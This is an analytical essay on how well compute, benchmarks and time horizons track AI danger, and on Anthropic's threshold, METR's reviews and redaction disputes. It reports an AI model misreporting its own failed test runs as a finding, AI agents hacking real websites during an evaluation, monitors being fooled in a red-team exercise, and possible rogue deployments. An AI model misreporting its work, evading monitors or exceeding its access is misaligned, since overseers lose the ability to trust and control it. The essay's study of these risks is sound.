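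Forecasters could make such cases easier to judge by reporting the chance of each arrival date separately from the risk at that date, as Lifland did in a 2022 table. Lifland's timelines have since become much shorter, and updating the table would show whether the estimated risk for each date has also risen.

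## How well do compute and capability trends measure danger?

Most of the news that forecasters react to is about computing power or benchmark scores, and both are several steps away from a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, computing power has to produce capabilities, those capabilities have to work outside a test, someone (or the AI system itself) has to do harm with them, and the harm has to spread faster than people can contain it. A model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for its risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, and training compute is a less direct one.

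Each step between compute and harm can weaken the correlation between them. Suppose training compute has a correlation of 0.9 with benchmark ability, ability has one of 0.7 with real-world effect, and effect has one of 0.5 with harm. If the relationships are linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and harm is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32. Compute would then account for about a tenth of the variation in harm. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real correlations, though the one between compute and ability is probably the strongest.

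### From compute to capability

By 2024, regulators had begun to use compute to pick out models for oversight, and researchers were already arguing about how well it measures danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as the most suitable first filter because it correlates with ability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they also called it an imperfect proxy that should not determine a model's safety measures by itself. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

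Hooker's objection has aged well. Faster growth in training compute explains neither the acceleration of 2024 nor Anthropic's recent speedup.

One reason is that developers can use computing power when a model runs instead of when it trains. The simplest way is to let the model try many times and keep the best answer. If it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will include a correct answer 88% of the time. This helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer, which a hacker can do by checking whether the attack worked. But real attempts are less independent. GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks close to its time horizon, and more tries probably wouldn't have helped much.

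Developers can also build on a model that already exists. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a chosen subject, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute. If the original run used 10²⁶ operations, a developer could add a dangerous speciality with fewer than 10²⁴ more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of specialised models that are dangerous even though training them from scratch takes little compute. A model trained only on biological data might be one.

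Better algorithms make the problem worse every year by reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, or between about 5 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ across Epoch's interval. The size of the largest training run therefore helps predict when someone will first reach an ability, but not how many others can soon copy it. For misuse, the smallest run that reaches the ability may matter more than the largest one.

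### From benchmark scores to finished work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In the November 2026 round, Hong found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tied for the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached a contractor's level.

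*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Some of the mistakes were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

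Benchmarks tend to make AI look better than this, partly because their designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. A METR note (2026) on the limits of time horizons, by one of the original paper's main authors, explains that this is hard to avoid because developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade. To produce scores that don't overstate real performance, a test-maker would need to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it.

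Partial success is often worth little, which further widens the gap between scores and finished work. Suppose a client accepts a piece of work only if it meets all ten requirements. If a model meets each requirement independently, its chance of producing acceptable work is as follows:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
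| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real failures cluster on the hardest requirements, so the true figures would differ. But if average quality rises steadily, AI could still finish almost no work for years and then suddenly finish a great deal. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, may show the start of such an increase. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%, though better software around the model accounts for some of the increase.

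Even a high score on this index would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it along with two similar benchmarks and found that their tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, unlike most jobs.

Slow progress at ordinary work is weak evidence of safety. Making a pathogen, like much ordinary work, takes many steps that all have to succeed, which may be why AI models that scored well on virology tests did not help novices in a laboratory. If the chances of success at each step multiply, most of the rise in overall success would come from the last few improvements in reliability, and earlier results would look reassuring.

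### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, is easier to relate to real work than an index score, but too few of METR's tasks are hard enough to test the best models. METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reports. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its time horizon lies beyond most of the data, so a handful of results determine the estimate. With only five tasks, one result can change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

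The interval for Mythos Preview covers 2.7 doublings, which is eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or 17 months if it doubles every 196 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical model matters less than this uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested its assumptions, it found that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by only 10% to 15%.

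Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. For many long tasks, it relies on estimates of how long a person would need. The note on limitations cites a warning from METR's Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If tasks estimated at 16 hours really take eight, a model that completes them may not have improved, even though the length of tasks it can do seems to have doubled.

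The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that ratio still held, a 16-hour software horizon would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes of visual computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes when making coffee in the real world.

A 50% success rate matters more for some dangers than for others. Someone who puts AI in charge of a power grid needs it to succeed nearly every time. METR can't measure reliability that high, because measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has in total. An attacker who can try again needs far less reliability, so for misuse the 50% horizon may understate what a model can do.

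The long-run trend is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors for one model hardly change the average doubling time. Extrapolating the trend is less reliable. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move the forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

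METR has begun to test the missing kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

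### From general ability to harm

A model that does well at real work is still better at some kinds than others, and a general index averages over the differences. Before the latest releases, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee found the order reversed on software engineering, where Fable had 167 and Astra 164 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The software score is probably more useful than the general index for judging the risk of cyberattacks.

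An index of ability also doesn't measure what a model tends to do or what its developer lets it do. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards mean that someone with criminal plans could do much less with it than with Mythos. Similarly, a new model might score ten points higher whether it had become more or less honest.

Some specific dangers do rise with general ability. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, built it to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos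 Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, occasionally guided the model. The money paid for running an existing model, so measures of training compute would not include the computation used. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

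The general trend was a poor guide to when this would happen. In the year before the attack, the best index score rose at close to its usual pace, while this skill went from almost nothing to the level of top experts. A forecaster could have expected AI to get better at breaking codes, but no score on the index marks the change from useless to dangerous.

AI's test scores in biology have not yet led to a similar result in the laboratory, perhaps because a model can test and retry ideas for a mathematical attack by itself, entirely on a computer, whereas growing a virus also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

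The LEAP experts thought a serious AI-driven incident by 2050 was far more likely than a global catastrophe. Whether an incident becomes a catastrophe depends on how people respond and how well hospitals, governments and networks keep working. Trends in compute and benchmark scores don't measure these factors.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that these later steps will be slow. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them.

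Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's ability from its power, meaning its capacity to change the world. An AI can be very good at mathematics and still control nothing until people connect it to money, machines or weapons. People can decide how much control to give it and keep monitoring how it uses that control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and similar institutions face strict rules and have a lot to lose.

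They also expect defences to adapt. Software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own products before attackers do. Other protections, such as email filters that block fraudulent messages, can work whether a person or a model wrote the message. If they are right, a faster rise in benchmark scores adds much less danger than it seems, because people will still decide how quickly to use the new abilities and will have time to correct mistakes.

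In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenarios they had criticised. Both sides thought most existing benchmarks would soon saturate, even if AI still failed at mundane tasks. They also agreed that a much stronger form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They mainly disagreed about whether companies were likely to do so.

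Much of the recent evidence fits the essay. Epoch's staff can't hand most of their work to models with record scores, and AI's effect on economic output has been small. After METR's November update, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. However, Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues removed from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. They expect much larger economic effects as AI reaches the human standard on more tasks. Adoption may be slow partly because AI is unreliable, in which case it could speed up as the models improve.

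### Dangers that don't need wide adoption

The essay's argument is weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. The attack on HAWK took one person, one model and about a week. A criminal group also doesn't need a regulator's approval, can accept many failures, and doesn't have to fit AI into an existing organisation.

Slow adoption can favour attackers. If a hospital takes years to adopt AI, it may also take years to adopt AI-based defences or replace vulnerable software. The signature scheme HAWK was easy to withdraw because nobody depended on it yet. Anthropic told its designers about an attack in June, a month before publishing it, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com. Replacing a signature scheme already protecting websites and bank payments would have taken much longer.

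Finding the weakness before anyone used HAWK was a success for defence, so the case is consistent with the claim that defences adapt. But the outcome depended on who found the weakness first. If AI doubles an attack's chance of success while defenders halve the number of vulnerable systems, the expected damage stays about the same. Judging the danger requires knowing both rates, and capability trends give at most a rough idea of the first.

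AI companies are the other place where slow adoption offers little protection. Their staff can use a new model months before the public does, and the company can reorganise its research around it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled concerns one company using its own AI, so it would matter even if no hospital or factory ever bought the product. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

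In the joint article, both sides accepted part of this concern, agreeing that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. But such an explosion would require AI to do the parts of research that need good judgement. Designing tests is part of that work, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which is evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

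### More direct measures of danger

AI developers already measure some dangerous abilities separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also covers safeguards and threat modelling (working out how someone could use the model to do harm). Such assessments measure danger more directly than a general index does, but they still mostly measure what a model can do. The table lists possible measures that would come closer to the harm itself, along with their main weaknesses.

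| Danger | More direct measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | How many more people complete difficult laboratory work with AI than without it | Small trials miss modest effects, and newer models appear before the results do |
| Cyberattacks | How often AI breaks into well-defended systems, and how fast defenders fix the flaws it finds | Test systems may be easier to attack than real ones |
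| Loss of control | How often a model deceives people or avoids oversight when it doesn't expect a test | A capable model may recognise the test |
| Automated AI research | How fast companies progress internally, and how they divide computing power between capabilities and safety | Companies control access to the data |
| Failure of critical systems | Which power grids, markets and weapons depend on AI, and whether people can take over if it fails | Operators have little reason to publish this |

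Even a direct test can understate a model's ability if the testers give up too soon. An Anthropic researcher asked Claude to improve the best attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Claude at first said this was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to assume so and need a good amount of prompting, and Claude began to look for new ideas. About a week later, it had an attack at least 200 times faster than the best one known.

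Checking the attack took longer than finding it. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If dangerous abilities keep getting harder to verify, evaluators may still be checking one model's results after its successor is in use.

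## Does tracking AI progress help safety?

Tracking AI progress means measuring compute, abilities and the pace of research often enough to see where they are heading. The measurements are expensive and imperfect, and tests keep becoming too easy for the best models, so their value for safety is open to question. Supporters argue that knowing the trend gives people time to prepare and lets governments and companies decide in advance when stronger safeguards must start. Outsiders can also use the measurements to check developers' claims, and safety researchers can use them to decide which problems are urgent.

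### How much warning does a trend give?

A steeper trend leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready before AI can complete tasks of some dangerous length. If METR's time horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows 3.6-fold in a year, so the work must begin when AI can do tasks a little over a quarter as long. If it doubles every 89 days, the work must begin when AI can do tasks only a seventeenth as long, when the danger will still look remote. So if the trend steepens, a trigger for starting work that once left enough time can leave too little a few years later.

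Anthropic's early safety policy set a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a dangerous level of ability. At the recent pace of 15× a year, a developer would use up that buffer in about eight months, and at twice the pace in four. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

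Trends also affect which safety work is worth starting. If AI is likely to automate most AI research within a few years, a theory that needs twenty years of human effort will probably arrive too late, while better monitoring of AI agents inside companies would help immediately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of such monitoring, in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

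### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, which a developer can calculate before a model is finished. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that is dangerous.

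California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophe much more broadly than forecasters do, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

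The largest training runs passed both thresholds before either set of duties applied. If the largest run uses C operations, the threshold is T and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the largest runs passed the threshold this many years earlier:

ln(C / T) / ln(g)

The largest known run, for Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the European threshold. At 5× growth per year, a 50-fold increase takes ln(50) / ln(5), or about 2.4 years. Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× for annual growth gives a range of 2.2 to 2.8 years. The table extends the calculation to developers whose runs are a hundredth as large, assuming their compute grows at the same rate.

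| Threshold | Largest runs pass it | Runs a hundredth as large pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Early 2023 | End of 2025 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | Mid-2024 | Spring 2027 |

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year, including many that are well behind the leaders. But it also misses more models with the abilities that worried lawmakers, because better algorithms let developers reach those abilities with less compute each year.

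Raising the compute threshold fivefold each year would keep attention on the few developers most likely to reach new abilities first, but it would also exempt many models as capable as those the law originally covered. Keeping the threshold fixed does more to limit the spread of known dangers, but it creates more paperwork for companies and regulators. The right choice depends on which danger the law is meant to address. The Commission can change its threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to review California's definitions every year from 2027. The Commission and the department will both need current data on compute and algorithms. Even then, a compute threshold will only be a first filter, because compute is a poor measure of danger.

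### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how much compute went into it. Anthropic's policy has one for the automation of AI research, and it is unusual because it depends partly on the speed of a trend. The company will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" that meets these conditions:

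- Overall AI abilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as it would otherwise expect. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.
- The automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to hiring or extra compute.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

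Doubling the rate of progress again means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9× a year, as in the policy's example, it would have to grow 81× in a year.

Anthropic has revised this threshold several times since introducing it in October 2024, most recently in July 2026. The July revision covers cases where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down. For example, if AI doubled the pace but a chip shortage halved it, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace would stay the same. That makes sense for a test designed to catch runaway acceleration, but AI would still be doing much of the research, and people could lose track of how their models are built without ever triggering the test.

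Frequent revision of thresholds is itself a weakness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would rather companies honoured a threshold even when they thought it shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to rationalise when they are rushing to release a model. He also expects companies to act on obvious dangers that their rules missed, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made seemingly good release decisions.

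### From the February report to the November review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed the section on automated research twice. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. It found that the staff survey was weak and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

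METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a field of research. Anthropic then planned to revise the public report. The review didn't change anyone's estimate of the risk much, but it exposed errors that readers of the original report might have missed.

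The next report, published in August, covered models as of July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays its public conclusion that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The private version that METR read was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

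The wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold was also a factor of two. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below it, when its own staff thought it might not be.

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. That same week, Anthropic said in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, because METR found that the company's progress has roughly doubled.

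The condition that AI be a plausible cause is easy to meet, since METR attributes most of the speedup to AI. The required doubling is harder to establish. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, but METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was unusually slow for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above that period's average, METR's main benchmark estimate falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times, and the threshold has not been crossed. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

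METR's review appeared 113 days after the date the August report covered. Time horizons have recently doubled every 89 days, so Anthropic may have had considerably stronger models by the time the public learned that its July models might have crossed the threshold. The policy shortens this delay in some cases by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

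### What would crossing the threshold require?

Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop training or using its models. Its plan for this level of ability includes ambitious research on security, complete records of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave. If the public version of a risk report covering such a model leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must also have at least one outside organisation review the report.

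The policy recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, including its own chief executive or a hostile state that tries to steal the models. It should also show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. But Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

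Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally advanced model, and this promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The first looks unlikely to apply soon because OpenAI's best public model roughly ties with Anthropic's on the Epoch index, and the second because Anthropic would need strong evidence about every serious competitor's safeguards. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

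Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers paused and others did not. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post published the same day, anticipates that some people will be upset by the move away from hard commitments, and points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy.

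Anthropic's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Crossing the threshold has such weak consequences that it mainly informs governments and other companies that a dangerous stage may have begun, and they have to decide whether to do anything. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion has no automatic effect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an external review, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so for the August report.

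SB 53 does little to enforce Anthropic's voluntary policy. Large developers can face penalties for breaking the safety plans they publish under the law, but Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so breaking the voluntary policy would not automatically break the law.

### Tracking by governments

Governments have also begun to publish data on AI trends. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The models it tested could complete about a tenth of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and half of them by late 2025. The length of cyber tasks they could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

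The institute also tracked safeguards, which few others do. Its experts found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time they needed to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. This suggests that some safeguards were improving quickly, though seven hours would not deter a determined attacker. A forecaster who saw only the cyber results would have missed this improvement and concluded that the danger was growing quickly.

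In the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 experts summarise research on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards for about 30 governments, without recommending particular policies. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The second edition came out in February 2026, a year after the first, with shorter updates in between because a yearly report goes out of date so quickly. More frequent forecasts, such as the weekly AIRO figures, can help fill the gaps between reports.

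Public reports matter most to people who have no inside information. At a U.S. Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, METR president Chris Painter told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Without such facts, legislators would have to choose between the companies' accounts and those of their critics.

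### Could published trends make things worse?

A published trend can also speed up the progress it measures. If model performance improves predictably with compute, investors can estimate what a larger training run would achieve, and they may be more willing to pay for it. Chipmakers planned around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, and their planning helped make it come true. Similarly, a forecast that one country will soon build superintelligence could persuade another to try to build it first.

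A forecast can also prove wrong because people act on its warning. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, mainly because their models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. So far, evidence of fast progress seems to have encouraged both restraint and competition, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

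Publishing AI trends helps safety if it lengthens the time between the start of serious preparation and the arrival of dangerous systems, and hurts if it shortens that time. For example, if publishing a trend brings those systems forward by one month but makes governments start preparing six months earlier, people gain five months. The leading developers already have better data on their own models than any outsider does, so public trends probably speed them up less than they speed up investors and late entrants. Governments start with the least information and have the most to gain, which favours publishing as long as they act on what they learn.

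### The Mechanize dispute

Some people who collect data for safety research later use their skills to advance AI. In April 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, launched Mechanize. The company's stated aim was to automate all work in the economy. It planned to build simulated workplaces where AI companies could train and test their agents.

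Much of Epoch's funding had come from donors concerned about AI risk. Critics argued that this money had paid for research, expertise and a reputation that would now speed up the development those donors feared. Some people already distrusted Epoch because OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's involvement, and Besiroglu later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

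The Mechanize case doesn't show that Epoch's public data did much to advance AI. Mechanize's founders could have started the company without a database of training runs, and they disagreed with many of Epoch's donors about whether faster automation was dangerous. Regulators and safety researchers also rely on Epoch's figures, including those used in the threshold calculation above.

The FrontierMath case is more worrying, because a benchmark can help a developer directly. An engineer can use a large set of hard problems with checkable answers to train a model or as a target, but has little use for a chart of chip sales. Funders could reduce the risk by requiring benchmark makers to keep most of their problems private and disclose their funding. They could also require makers to give AI companies no privileged access, though this would make expensive tests harder to fund.

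### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic justified withholding evidence from the public by citing the fear of helping rivals. Its agreement with METR let the company redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, Brinsa reports. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate.

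The argument is reasonable if faster AI research is dangerous, because instructions for speeding it up are then dangerous too. Cotra unintentionally provides some support for it. Cotra argues that publishing safety practices is valuable because competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. But rivals could learn how to speed up research in the same way.

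But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company is preparing to sell shares. Outsiders can't tell how much it withheld for safety and how much for profit. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Companies have been more open about how their models behave than about how fast they are progressing, and evidence about their rate of progress seems to be harder to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it contained fewer secrets to protect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, also had no important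 redactions except those it noted.

One alternative is to show the full evidence to a government. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If legislators kept the evidence secret, they could act on it without revealing it to rivals, but independent scientists still couldn't check METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also publish the details after a delay. If its rate of progress has doubled, a six-month delay would make them as outdated as a one-year delay used to. They would be less useful to competitors, but also less useful as a warning.

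### Can METR act as a check?

METR depends on the companies it examines for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

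Amodei has promised METR or a similar group ongoing, employee-like access, and has compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. The comparison is weak because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public by criticizing the February report and the August wording, so it can provide useful information. But Gyges is right that it can't stop the company from doing anything.

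### METR's proposal for informing the public

METR wants outsiders to assess whole companies at regular intervals, including the models the companies use only internally. Assessments usually cover one model when its developer releases it, so they miss systems such as Model 2, which Anthropic intends to use only internally. Mowshowitz describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

METR tried this approach in February and March 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected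 more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. Benchmark trends alone could not have supported these conclusions, which also depend on how companies monitor their agents.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside evaluators should investigate the main questions about loss of control as scientists would. Much of the discussion is instead about having them verify companies' safety claims, but Cotra thinks most of those claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that researchers outside the industry can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. Some information would still be kept secret, and METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack left out the prompts and code its investigators used.

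Publishing such evidence can also help other companies find problems they have missed. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, its AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past records, prompted by what had happened at OpenAI.
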